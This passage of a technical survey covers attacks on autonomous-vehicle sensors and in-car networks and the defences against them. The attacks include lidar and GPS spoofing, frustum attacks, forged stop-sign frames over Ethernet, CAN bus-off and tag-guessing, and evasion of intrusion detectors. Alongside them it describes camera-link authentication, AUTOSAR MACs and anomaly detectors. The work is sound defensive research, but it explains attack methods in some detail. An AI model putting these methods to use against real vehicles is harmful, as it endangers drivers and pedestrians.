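Zhang and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the satellite and lidar positions disagree. This needs only a subtraction and a threshold, but lidar positions are not always reliable either. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports lidar attacks that shifted a vehicle's estimated position by 4.2 metres or more. Motion sensors can provide another comparison, but *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (Jung and Yoon, 2025) reports a way around such checks.

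In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues use lane markings to detect and correct sideways drift. Many cars already detect lanes, so the extra computation should be small. The method works only where the markings are visible and the lane detector has no backdoor.

### Comparing sensors, and how attackers fool the comparison

If the lidar registers a wall and the camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing the two sensors' lists of a few dozen objects should take well under a millisecond. Producing separate lists may take much more computation, because a car like Sony Honda's merges its sensor data inside a single network. *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes tracking objects separately for each sensor before combining the tracks, and adding a monitor that estimates whether the sensors disagree more than chance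 would explain.

But camera and lidar data can match and still be wrong. A camera shows an object's direction much more accurately than its distance. Each patch of the picture covers a region of space shaped like a pyramid with its tip cut off, called a frustum. Duke University's *WARNING* explains that a few false lidar points inside that region, in front of or behind a real car, can shift the car's apparent position by several metres and still match the picture. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, this frustum attack worked on six designs, three of which combined camera and lidar.

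Combining sensors can also fail when conditions leave only one of them useful. At night, a car may rely on a thermal camera to find pedestrians. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) reviews an attack on thermal cameras that lowered detection accuracy by about 45% even when the software also used an ordinary camera. In real-world tests, the attack hid pedestrians up to 100% of the time and created false obstacles with a 91% success rate.

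Adding more lidars does not necessarily protect a vehicle against spoofing. Sato and colleagues point out that manufacturers avoid overlapping scans because lidars interfere with each other, so often only one lidar covers a given area.

Comparing sensor readings can show that two sensors disagree but not which one is wrong. If the car braked hard at every disagreement, an attacker could stop it at will. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as drivers do when they cannot see well, but consider the right response an open problem.

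### Checking plausibility over time

Real objects move continuously. If a vehicle compares lidar scans taken 100 milliseconds apart, an object approaching at 50 metres per second can come only 5 metres closer between them. A car that suddenly appears 6 metres ahead on an open road is suspicious, and so is a pedestrian who disappears when nothing nearby could block the lidar's view. Vehicles already track objects, so this check adds only a few calculations per object.

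The check needs some tolerance because detectors make mistakes. If 0.1% of comparisons produce a false alarm, ten comparisons a second would produce 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three suspicious results in a row removes most isolated errors but delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres.

An attack that begins early enough can avoid causing a sudden change. For example, a pedestrian hidden from the moment they come into range never appears in the record, so there is no sudden disappearance. False satellite positions can also drift gradually, and Zhang and colleagues expect monitoring the filter's internal state to have limited effect against them.

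Other checks use geometry. A solid object blocks the laser, so few points should appear behind it. CARLO and ShadowCatcher look for fake objects that break this rule, but the frustum attack got past both of them and a third defence, SVF.

### Small anomaly detectors

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Engineers train it on normal sensor data, which requires no examples of attacks. It should then reconstruct normal scenes well and unusual ones badly, and a large difference between the input and the reconstruction triggers an alarm.

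Ranjbar and colleagues describe an autoencoder for lidar data that examines the shape of a scene and how it changes over time. It was correct in 90.2% of tests, compared with 85.1% for an earlier detector. It takes up 98 kilobytes, compared with 1.14 megabytes for the earlier one, so it could fit into the on-chip memory of many accelerators.

The accuracy is less impressive for a car on the road. If the detector judged each lidar sweep separately and had the same error rate on normal scenes, it would raise about two false alarms a second at 20 sweeps a second. The car would need to combine many results before reacting. The result also may not carry over to real spoofing, because the test anomalies were artificial obstacles added to recorded data.

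Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a powerful autoencoder may reconstruct an anomaly so well that the anomaly raises no alarm, so a larger autoencoder is not always better. An even simpler detector might be enough for flooding attacks, since Sato and colleagues expect the random scatter of points to be easy to recognise.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers attack a model while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. They look for the weights *θ* that solve

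min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ],

where *x* is an input, *y* the correct answer, *δ* an allowed change to the input and *L* the model's error. The inner step finds the most harmful change, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it.

Searching for each change typically takes several passes through the network. With ten search steps per example, training needs about 11 times as much computation as usual, and the manufacturer has to repeat this work for every major retraining. The finished network has the same number of weights as before, so it needs no extra time or memory in the car. However, the method often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and compensating with a larger network adds to the car's workload.

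Training mainly protects a model against the kinds of change it was trained on. A model trained to handle stickers may still fail when someone projects stripes. This is one reason the Florida team changed how its systems calculate depth instead of just adding more training examples.

Sign memory also affects how much training helps. If training lowers an attack's success rate from 50% to 20% in each of five periods, the chance of hiding a sign falls from 3% to 0.03%, but the chance of faking one falls only from 97% to 67%. A car could require several detections before it remembers a sign, which would make faking a sign harder but hiding a real one easier.

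## Tampering between the camera and the steering

An attacker whose software is already running in the car can tamper with its data without using a sticker or a laser. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain altered camera frames and steering commands inside small research cars and measured how each attack affected the steering and the computer.

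### Eight attacks on a small car

The researchers used two cars but took their measurements from one, a Yahboom X3 with an Nvidia Jetson computer. Its camera delivers 30 frames a second. Software cuts off the top half of each frame, shrinks the rest to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a ResNet-18 network, which outputs the position of a target point on the road. A simple controller converts that point into steering and speed, and sends the motors a command every 50 milliseconds. The design allows 33 milliseconds for the network and 100 milliseconds from camera to motor.

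The researchers ran ten trials of each attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack. In two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, they added an adversarial pattern to the picture just before it reached the network. FGSM calculates this pattern in one step, while PGD refines it over ten.

In the table, steering deviation is the average difference from the mean steering value in runs without an attack. Steering values in a short log of normal driving are about 0.29, so a deviation of 0.72 is large.

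| Attack | Where it happens | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 | – | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | in front of the camera | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| Noise added to frames | camera to preprocessing | 0.20 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Frames replaced by a synthetic road | camera to preprocessing | 0.34 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Frames delayed | camera to preprocessing | 0.07 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
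| Frames dropped | camera to preprocessing | 0.08 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| FGSM pattern | preprocessing to network | 0.27 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD pattern | preprocessing to network | 0.42 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Output replaced | network to controller | 0.72 | +2.1% | −0.3% |

Some results varied a lot between trials. The 95% confidence interval for the steering deviation with replaced outputs runs from 0.23 to 1.22, and the interval for the processing time with delayed frames includes zero.

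### Recognising an attack by its side effects

The attacks affect the measurements differently. Replacing the output changes the steering greatly but hardly affects the computer's timing. Delaying or dropping frames cuts the frame rate by three quarters but barely changes the steering. PGD disturbs all three measurements.

A monitor could therefore track three numbers per frame and compare each with its usual range, which takes a few operations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different response to each pattern. If the steering changes while the timing stays normal, the controller should limit how fast the wheels can turn and check where the command came from. If frames arrive late, the computer should discard old ones and give the control program priority. If all three numbers change, it should stop the slow computation and restart the perception program.

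The researchers did not build this monitor or test any defence, so its rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown. It would also need to know the normal steering values. The researchers knew these for their fixed track, but on an unfamiliar road, steering for a sharp bend can look like a hijacked command. Comparing the network's output with the command that reaches the motor controller works on any road. This check takes one subtraction and would expose a replaced output, but not an altered frame.

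The timing also depends on how the researchers carried out the attacks. PGD slowed the car because the car's processor had to calculate the attack patterns. An attacker who prepared a pattern in advance would avoid most of that delay. FGSM and the projected lane lines caused almost the same steering deviation, so a monitor could not distinguish them without the difference in timing.

The attacker in these trials knows the whole model and can change any software between the camera and the motors. This attacker could probably falsify the monitor's numbers too, unless the monitor runs on a separate safety core that takes its own measurements.

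The small steering deviation under the delay attacks is weak evidence of how dangerous they would be on a motorway, because the small car drove at only 1 to 2 metres per second. At a quarter of the normal frame rate, a new picture arrives every 133 milliseconds. The small car moved about 20 centimetres in that time, while a car at 90 km/h would move 3.3 metres. Above 3 metres per second, the small car's steering varied so much even without an attack that the effects of attacks became harder to recognise.

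The car also had only one camera. A vehicle with several sensors might detect an altered frame, but extra sensors don't protect against a replaced steering command. The trials measured steering values, not the car's path, so they don't show how often an attack would have caused a crash.

### Slow software and false timestamps

ResNet-18 performs the same number of operations on every picture, so a crafted picture cannot slow it down. The workload of other driving software depends on the scene. A tracking program, for example, takes longer when the detector reports more objects, so an attacker can slow it down with an image that makes the detector report many false ones.

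According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), an attack called SlowTrack made the tracking step 454 times slower and the whole perception pipeline 28 times slower. Another attack, CP-Freezer, targets cars that share sensor data. Its crafted messages raised the time per frame to more than three seconds on a real test vehicle. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an adversarial sticker slowed the object detector of a car following another in 40 simulated runs, all of which ended in a collision.

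A car can limit such delays by giving each step a deadline and a maximum number of objects. But false objects might then fill the list and push out real ones, so the rule for choosing which objects to keep needs as much testing as the maximum.

An attacker can also leave the software's speed alone and falsify the time. Programs that combine camera and lidar data commonly pair each frame with the scan whose timestamp is closest, and accept the pair if

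|*t*_C − *t*_L| ≤ *τ*,

where *t*_C and *t*_L are the two timestamps and *τ* is the tolerance. They do not compare the contents. An attacker who puts a current timestamp on an old scan can therefore make the software merge two different moments.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that delaying the lidar by one scan lowered a standard accuracy score for detecting cars by up to 88.5%. At ten scans a second, that delay is 100 milliseconds, during which an oncoming car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres. Delaying the camera by three frames lowered the accuracy of tracking cars by 73%. In simulation, the attack made a car running Autoware collide with obstacles or brake for no reason.

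The Sony Honda computer merges only data with matching exposure times, so an attacker who could forge those times might get it to accept a mismatched pair. Shahriar and colleagues point out that the usual protocol for synchronising clocks on a car's Ethernet network has no built-in cryptographic authentication.

### A stop sign inserted on the way to the computer

Attackers can also change camera frames before they reach the driving computer. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) describes a robber who wants a car to stop and has taken over another device on its Ethernet network. The robber doesn't need access to the brakes, because the driver assistance system will brake safely by itself if a stop sign appears in the video.

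The researchers used a Kia Niro test car whose camera splits each frame into about 265 packets. Their tool sent forged packets, each carrying the correct frame number, slightly before the genuine ones, and the computer accepted them. Changing less than a tenth of the frame was enough to add a sign that an object detector recognised. The researchers did not connect the detector to the brakes.

Software that looked for odd packet numbers, colours or movement caught crude versions of the attack but not careful ones. A more successful defence has the camera change the width of every frame by a small random number of pixels. If the attacker prepares the forged pixels for the wrong width, the inserted sign slants. With an error of four pixels, each row shifts four pixels further sideways than the one above, so the top and bottom of a 50-row sign end up almost 200 pixels out of line.

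The best attack against this defence displayed a stop sign for 0.2 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of success, while the car takes about 2.5 seconds to stop. The defence needs no keys and works with existing cameras, but Peri and Wool assume that the attacker cannot intercept the commands sent to the camera, which include the requested width.

### Authenticating the camera link

A message authentication code (MAC) gives stronger protection because it does not depend on the attacker being too slow or missing some of the traffic. Most car cameras send their pictures in CSI-2, a format from the industry group MIPI Alliance. *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, also from the group, outlines four specifications that add authentication and optional encryption to CSI-2. Only members can read the full specifications, which makes outside review harder.

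Fowler, Chen and Johnson (2023), in *Cyber Security for CMOS Image Sensors*, describe how such a system typically works:

1. At startup, the image sensor sends a signed certificate, and the receiving chip checks it with a public key in its own permanent memory.
2. The chip generates a random MAC key, encrypts it with the sensor's public key and sends it to the sensor.
3. The sensor decrypts the MAC key with a private key that never leaves the sensor.
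4. For every frame, the sensor computes a tag from the MAC key, the picture and a number it uses only once.
5. The chip computes the tag again and compares the two.

In this version, the sensor does not check what is receiving its images. MIPI's framework also lets the sensor and the receiver prove their identities to each other, using certificates or keys installed in advance.

The devices between the sensor and the chip need no keys and cannot change a frame unnoticed. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* contrasts this with the MACsec standard, which protects each network connection separately, so a hacked device between two connections could alter the data passing through it. *Securing the AI-Driven Vehicle* (C Suriyanarayanan and Iacob, 2026) nevertheless proposes MACsec for the whole route from sensors to steering and brakes, with keys from a hardware root of trust.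 This approach suits cars that already send everything over Ethernet.

Commands to the camera also need protection. In one version of their attack, Peri and Wool used an ordinary camera command to briefly switch off the genuine video. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* reports that a specification for authenticating commands to CSI-2 cameras came out in December 2025.

### Protecting only part of a frame

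Pisipati and Elias, in *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation*, list the levels of protection that a sensor and chip can agree on:

- authentication and encryption of the whole frame
- authentication of the whole frame, without encryption
- authentication of selected lines
- authentication of selected blocks of pixels
- no protection

The level can change from one frame to the next. The sensor can also send tags more than once per frame, which helps the chip detect a problem sooner.

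Protecting fewer lines saves power and keeps the sensor cooler, which helps image quality, as Hawkes and Wietfeldt, in *Security framework protects automotive image sensor data*, explain. But Fowler and colleagues consider partial protection very weak, even when the sensor chooses the protected part at random. Suppose the tag covers a random fraction *f* of the lines, and an attacker changes *k* lines without knowing which ones it covers. The chance that the chip notices nothing is about

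*P* = (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If the authentication tag covers a quarter of the image lines, a forged sign 20 lines tall goes undetected 0.3% of the time, but a change to one line goes undetected 75% of the time. Partial protection may therefore catch a pasted stop sign but miss a small adversarial pattern. If the protected lines follow a regular pattern, an attacker who learns it can change only the other lines and never fail a check. Authenticating the whole frame is safer for any camera that helps to steer.

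### The data rate of one camera

onsemi (2024), a sensor manufacturer, describes a car camera sensor with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels. At 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, it would produce

3,840 × 2,160 × 12 × 30 ≈ 3.0 billion bits per second,

or about 373 megabytes. This is close to the 10¹³ bits an hour that Fowler and colleagues give for a car sensor. A newer model, according to Mouser's *onsemi Hyperlux AR0823AT 2.1µm 8.3MP CMOS Image Sensor*, can deliver 60 frames a second, which would double the rate.

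MIPI offers two ways to compute the tag. AES-CMAC encrypts every 16-byte block and has to finish one before starting the next. AES-GMAC replaces nearly all of those encryptions with multiplications, and a circuit can do several of these at once. The MIPI Alliance recommends CMAC for simpler sensors below about 2 billion bits per second and GMAC for faster ones.

A frame from the camera above has 777,600 blocks. A circuit running at 300 megahertz has about 13 clock cycles for each block, which is enough for even a fairly simple design. Keeping up with the camera is harder in software. The table assumes that a processor core checks 1 gigabyte per second with special encryption instructions and 100 megabytes per second without them.

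| Where the chip checks the tag | Time for one frame | Share of one core at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| dedicated circuit | finishes as the frame arrives | none |
| core with encryption instructions | 12.4 ms | 37% |
| core without them | 124 ms | 373%, so it cannot keep up |

Eight such cameras would occupy three fast cores all the time, so a carmaker should choose a chip that checks the tags in hardware. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) describes a circuit from the chip-design company Synopsys that does this at the full speed of the link and can give each camera its own key.

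One 16-byte tag per frame adds almost nothing to the data, and one per line would add about 0.3%. With one tag per frame, though, the chip cannot finish checking a frame until its last line has arrived. It can start preprocessing earlier, but the result should not affect the steering until the check is finished.

### What a valid tag proves

*Signing Right Away* (2025) describes camera authentication as a guarantee between the sensor and the receiving chip within a closed system.

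| Attack | Effect of authenticating the link |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the camera | the new camera fails, unless the attacker has extracted a valid key |
| Another device inserts or changes frames | the tag does not match |
| Another device replays old frames | the check fails because the tag depends on the frame number |
| Someone cuts the cable or blocks frames | a timeout reveals the loss but cannot restore the picture |
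| Someone alters the scene outside the car | none |
| Malware changes frames after the check | none |
| Malware changes the steering command | none |

Link authentication would have stopped none of the eight attacks on the small car. The projector attack took place in front of the camera, and the other seven ran on the car's own computer, which receives frames after they have been checked.

Extending the protection further into the computer is difficult because preprocessing changes the pixels, so the sensor's tag no longer matches. The preprocessing could run in a trusted execution environment that computes a new tag for its output. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150 kilobytes at 8 bits per colour, so computing the tag at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 0.15 milliseconds. The accelerator or another protected program would have to check this tag just before running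 the neural network. MACs on the vehicle network can protect the steering command after it leaves the computer.

### When a frame fails its check

A single wrong bit can make a tag check fail, so a failed check does not always mean an attack. Fowler and colleagues estimate that a link with one error in 10¹² bits would corrupt several frames an hour. A simple error-correcting code could reduce this to one uncorrected error in more than 73,000 years, provided errors occur independently. A loose connector can produce many errors at once, so uncorrected errors will be more common in practice.

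onsemi (2023) leaves the response to the car's main processor, since different systems need different responses. The mildest response is to drop the frame. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 100 km/h moves 0.9 metres before the next one arrives, and the tracking software can usually predict where objects will be by then.

If ten frames an hour failed at random, three in a row would fail only about once in 12 million hours. Three consecutive failures are therefore a reasonable signal for a stronger response, and waiting for them takes a tenth of a second. The car also needs to count failures over a longer period. Otherwise an attacker could spoil two frames out of every three and cut the useful frame rate to ten a second without triggering that response.

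The car could then stop using that camera, slow down and rely on its other sensors. It could also ask the driver to take over, but it has to keep driving safely until they do. If the driver needs five seconds, a car at 100 km/h will cover about 140 metres in that time.

Attackers may trigger the fallback on purpose. If a car stopped whenever a camera's frames failed authentication, the robber in Peri and Wool's scenario could stop it by changing one bit in every frame, without forging a stop sign. Turning authentication off would not solve this, since the robber could still block the video or insert the sign.

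The fallback should therefore give an attacker as little control as possible over where the car stops. With enough working sensors, the car can continue at reduced speed to a safe stopping place. This requires a second camera or another sensor that covers the same view and uses a separate connection, because an attacker who controls a shared connection can disable both.

The car can also try to restore the camera by setting up new keys. The MIPI Alliance has been working on a startup mode that halves the number of exchanges this takes. If the checks keep failing, the car should save some of the rejected frames for the manufacturer. Scattered wrong bits would suggest a damaged cable, while an inserted stop sign would point to an attacker.

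## Fitting message authentication into a car's deadlines

A steering or braking command often travels in a message that holds only 8 bytes of data, too few for a full 16-byte authentication tag. The receiving ECU may also have only a few milliseconds to act. Carmakers therefore have to shorten the tags, use one tag for several messages, or send some messages without one.

### A shared wire without sender addresses

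Cars commonly send these commands over a Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch released in 1986. The ECUs on a CAN bus share two wires, and each receives every message. A message carries an identifier, up to 8 bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier usually indicates what the data represents, such as a steering angle.

No field in a CAN message identifies the sender. Serag, Tang and colleagues explain in *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (2025) that each identifier normally belongs to one ECU, but a compromised ECU can send messages with any identifier. The checksum does not reveal the false identifier, because the compromised ECU computes a correct checksum. Bosch designed CAN when a car's network had no outside connection, so an attacker would have needed physical access to the wires.

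A message's identifier also sets its priority. If two ECUs start sending at the same moment, a 0 on the wire overrides a 1, so the message with the lower identifier continues and the other ECU waits. An attacker who constantly sends messages with a very low identifier can keep all the other ECUs waiting. Authentication does not prevent this, because a rejected message takes up as much time on the wire as a genuine one.

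An attacker can also use CAN's error handling to silence an ECU. Each failed transmission adds 8 to the ECU's error counter, and the ECU stops communicating when the counter exceeds 255. An attacker who can spoil 32 transmissions in a row can therefore take a brake controller off the network. Serag and colleagues found that researchers have paid little attention to such attacks. Of the 107 papers on defences in their survey, 88 mainly address message integrity and only five mainly address availability.

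### Half a message for a 24-bit tag

AUTOSAR, a partnership that sets standards for car software, defines a profile called 24Bit-CMAC-8Bit-FV for short messages. The sender computes a 128-bit message authentication code (MAC) from the data and a counter, but transmits only 24 bits of the MAC and the last 8 bits of the counter. The receiver fills in the rest of the counter from its own copy, recomputes the MAC and compares the corresponding 24 bits with those it received. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old message.

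The tag and counter take up 4 bytes, or half the available space. A message with 4 bytes of data grows from 79 to 111 bits on the wire, an increase of about 40%. These figures include CAN's fixed fields but not the extra bits that keep receivers synchronised. If the data takes up more than 4 bytes, the sender has to split it over two messages.

A short tag is easier to guess. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible tags. At 100 random guesses a second, a forgery takes on average

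2²⁴ / 100 ≈ 168,000 seconds ≈ 47 hours.

This assumes that genuine messages keep advancing the counter, so the correct tag keeps changing. If an ECU let the attacker try every tag against the same counter value, the average would fall to about 23 hours.

A successful guess gets one message accepted, and the next forgery takes another 47 hours on average. One false steering command among 100 genuine ones a second would probably have little effect, but one false command to unlock the doors could be enough to let a thief in. An attacker guessing in 1,000 cars at once would succeed in one of them about every three minutes.

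The attack is also easy to detect. After ten seconds, the ECU has rejected 1,000 messages, far more than accidental errors should cause. It can then report the attack and ignore the affected command, although this lets the attacker trigger the car's fallback mode.

### SEDAN: planning security and timing together

Cryptography takes processor time, which can make the control software late. *SEDAN* (Kukkala, Pasricha and Bradley, 2020) therefore presents a method for planning a car's security and timing together. The method is for time-triggered networks such as FlexRay, which give each message a fixed place in a timetable. It would need changes to work on CAN, where a message may have to wait for others with higher priority.

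Ranjbar and colleagues, one of whom also worked on SEDAN, describe what happens at design time:

1. The method assigns each software task to an ECU. This determines which signals have to cross the network, since tasks on the same ECU can exchange data internally.
2. It packs the signals into messages. Several small signals can share one message and its protection.
3. It derives security requirements for each message, taking into account how dangerous a failure would be under the safety standard ISO 26262.
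4. It chooses the size of each encryption key and produces a timetable that meets the deadlines.

There are too many combinations to try, so SEDAN uses a search method called GRASP. GRASP builds a solution step by step, choosing randomly among the few best options at each step, then looks for small changes that improve it. Repeating the process with different random choices makes the search less likely to get stuck on a poor design.

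Key size affects timing because longer keys need more computation. The encryption standard AES processes each block in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Suppose control tasks keep an ECU busy 87% of the time, and encryption with 128-bit keys would take another 10%. With 256-bit keys, encryption would take about 14%, which would overload the ECU by bringing the total to about 101%. If only half of the encryption work used the longer keys, the total would be about 99%.

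While the car is running, SEDAN distributes shared secret keys to the ECUs, which use them to encrypt and authenticate messages. A simple scheduler then sends the messages according to the timetable.

In experiments with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, SEDAN met all the safety-critical deadlines and achieved better security than earlier methods. *Security-Aware Design of Time-Critical Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later chapter by Kukkala, Bradley and Pasricha, gives a small example in which unoptimised security caused missed deadlines but the optimised version did not.

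Making a key longer than 128 bits does little against the attacks a car is likely to face, because nobody can feasibly guess even a 128-bit key. If the message carries only a 24-bit tag, an attacker has the same one-in-16.8-million chance of guessing the tag whatever the size of the key.

### What later work has changed

SEDAN treats every deadline as essential. El-Fatyany, Wang and colleagues, in *Emerging Architecture Design, Control, and Security Challenges in Software Defined Vehicles*, argue that this is stricter than safety requires. They draw a margin around the car's ideal path and call a design safe if the car always stays within that margin, even when some control tasks miss their deadlines.

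In one of their examples, four control tasks share a processor that has time for only two in each period. The schedule repeats every three periods:

| Task | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | runs | runs | misses |
| T2 | misses | runs | misses |
| T3 | runs | misses | runs |
| T4 | misses | misses | runs |

When a task misses its turn, the car may continue with the previous command. Engineers check whether this pattern of misses could take the car outside the margin. If not, the processor can handle twice as many tasks as a strict schedule would allow. Engineers could use this extra time for authentication instead of more control tasks, though El-Fatyany and colleagues leave that to future work.

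Researchers have also looked for ways to stop attackers from imitating other ECUs once they have extracted a shared key. A separate key for each pair of ECUs would work, but a message to five receivers would then need five tags, which would take up 15 bytes at 24 bits each.

*Caiba* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025) adds a device that changes bits of the message's authentication tag while the message is still on the wire. Receivers see a valid tag only if the message came from the right ECU. The method works with AUTOSAR's existing message protection and does not make messages longer, but the carmaker has to add the device to the bus and protect it against attack.

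A central monitor can also hold a different key for each sender and check each message's tag before the message ends. If the tag is wrong, the monitor deliberately causes an error so that all receivers discard the message. The receivers then don't have to check tags themselves. Serag and colleagues consider this approach suitable because tag checks produce very few false alarms.

### Minimising cost while the car stays safe

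SEDAN looks for the most security that fits within the deadlines. Ranjbar and colleagues suggest looking for the least protection that keeps the car safe, using the co-design method they apply to neural networks. That method starts with a model of how the car moves from one step to the next:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ), with *u*ₖ = *π*(*x*ₖ + *e*ₖ).

The symbols mean:

- *k*: the number of the time step
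- *x*ₖ: the car's state, such as its position, speed and heading
- *u*ₖ: the command to the steering, brakes or motor
- *w*ₖ: a disturbance such as wind, within a known range 𝓦
- *f*: the rule for calculating the next state
- *π*: the controller, which turns the estimated state into a command
- *e*ₖ: the error in the estimated state, within a range 𝓔(*θ*)
- *θ*: the design, such as the size of each neural network

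If 𝓡ₖ(*θ*) is the set of states the car could be in at step *k*, the set for the next step is

𝓡ₖ₊₁(*θ*) = { *f*(*x*, *π*(*x* + *e*), *w*) : *x* ∈ 𝓡ₖ(*θ*), *e* ∈ 𝓔(*θ*), *w* ∈ 𝓦 }.

The engineers then solve

min over *θ* of *C*(*θ*), subject to 𝓡ₖ(*θ*) ⊆ 𝓧 for every *k*,

where *C* is the cost in computing time or memory and 𝓧 is the set of safe states. To find which quantities need the larger networks, they increase the error in one quantity at a time and measure how much the reachable set grows.

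Ranjbar and colleagues have done this calculation only for neural networks that share a graphics processor. To apply it to messages, engineers could let *θ* also specify which messages have tags and how often. The command would become *u*ₖ = *π*(*x*ₖ + *e*ₖ) + *a*ₖ, where *a*ₖ is the change an attacker can make before a check catches it. If the ECU checked a secure tag on every message before acting, *a*ₖ would be zero, but without tags it could be any change the brakes and steering can carry out.

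Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so engineers use larger sets that are certain to contain them. A design that passes is safe if the model is correct, but a safe design can also fail, so the method can require more protection than necessary.

### One tag for five messages

Suppose the driving computer sends a braking command every 10 milliseconds and adds one tag for every five commands. The brake controller acts on each command immediately and detects any forgery within 50 milliseconds, when it checks the tag.

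If the forged command changes the car's acceleration by *a* for a time *t*, the errors in speed and position are

Δ*v* = *at* and Δ*d* = *at*² / 2.

With *a* = 8 m/s², roughly the deceleration of emergency braking on a dry road, the car's speed is off by at most 0.4 m/s and its position by at most 1 centimetre after 50 milliseconds. The tag and counter take up 4 bytes for every five messages instead of 20. Waiting for the tag before acting would remove these errors, but it would also delay genuine commands by up to 50 milliseconds.

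The example covers only the time until the brake controller detects the forgery, and the car then has to respond. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) explains that ISO 26262 defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it creates a hazard. Detection and response both have to fit into this interval, which ranges from a few milliseconds to some seconds.

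| Time until the forged command stops having an effect | Speed error | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.4 m/s | 1 cm |
| 150 ms | 1.2 m/s | 9 cm |
| 500 ms | 4 m/s | 1 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s | 4 m |

The speed error also remains after the forged command ends. An error of 0.4 m/s adds another 40 centimetres to the position error every second until the controller corrects the speed.

An attacker could forge commands in every group of five messages. If the brake controller carried on after each failed check, the false commands would add up, so it has to switch to a safe response after the first failure or the first few. But a failed check does not identify which of the five messages was false, and a single lost message also makes the check fail. A carmaker would have to balance a quick response against the number of unnecessary fallbacks.

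Steering needs a separate calculation, because a brief jerk could make a car skid on a wet bend. Firing an airbag cannot be undone, so that command needs its own tag, and the ECU has to check the tag before the airbag fires. The example also assumes that the attacker does not have the key.

### Intrusion detectors that learn normal traffic

If an attacker takes over the brake controller itself, its false readings carry valid tags. An intrusion detector can help by looking for messages that do not fit the car's usual behaviour. Ranjbar and colleagues compare three neural networks for this purpose, all from the group that developed SEDAN.

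INDRA is an autoencoder, like the small lidar anomaly detector, but it is trained on sequences of normal messages. It was tested against attacks that included flooding the network, suppressing messages, replaying old values and holding a signal constant. LATTE adds an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the most informative moments in a sequence. TENET uses a convolutional network, which needs far fewer parameters.

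| Detector | Detection | False alarms | Size | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INDRA | over 80% for many attacks | under 1% | reference for TENET | reference for TENET |
| LATTE | more accurate than INDRA | fewer than INDRA | 1.4 MB | 193 µs |
| TENET | 3% higher than INDRA, with 32.7% fewer missed attacks | not given | 94.6% fewer parameters than INDRA | 48.1% shorter than INDRA |

TENET's two detection figures are consistent if INDRA caught about 92% of attacks in that comparison and TENET about 94%. TENET would then still miss about one attack in 17. The delays of LATTE and TENET are not directly comparable because LATTE's delay is given as an absolute time and may have been measured on different hardware.

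LATTE is fast enough for a single type of message. At 100 checks a second, it would use about 2% of the processor's time. Checking 2,000 messages a second separately would use 39%, which a small ECU could not spare.

False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but at 100 checks a second it means

100 × 3,600 × 0.01 = 3,600 false alarms per hour,

or one every second. With 2,000 checks a second, there would be 72,000 an hour. To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving at 100 checks a second, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 3 in a billion.

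The car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every three hours, and five in a row about once in 28,000 hours. But an unusual manoeuvre such as hard braking may cause several false alarms in a row. Waiting also makes attacks harder to detect. If the detector catches each forged sequence 80% of the time, it catches five in a row only 33% of the time.

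A learned detector is therefore better suited to saving evidence and alerting the manufacturer than to controlling the brakes. Detectors that also destroy suspicious messages need an especially low false-alarm rate, because each false alarm removes a genuine command.

Some detectors measure the electrical signal instead of the data. ECUs differ slightly in the voltage they produce, which can reveal that a message came from the wrong ECU. Comparing arrival times at both ends of the bus can locate the sender to within 10 centimetres. These methods also work against an attacker with a stolen key, but not when a compromised ECU falsifies its own readings. Voltages drift over time, so the detector has to keep updating its reference values, and Serag and colleagues warn that attackers can use those updates to introduce false values.

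### Evading the detector

Attackers can craft messages to fool a detector, just as they craft images to fool a camera's network. *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which researchers prepared attacks on a substitute detector, trained on different data, and then tried them on two other detectors. The F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 95% to 38% for one detector and from 97% to 79% for the other.

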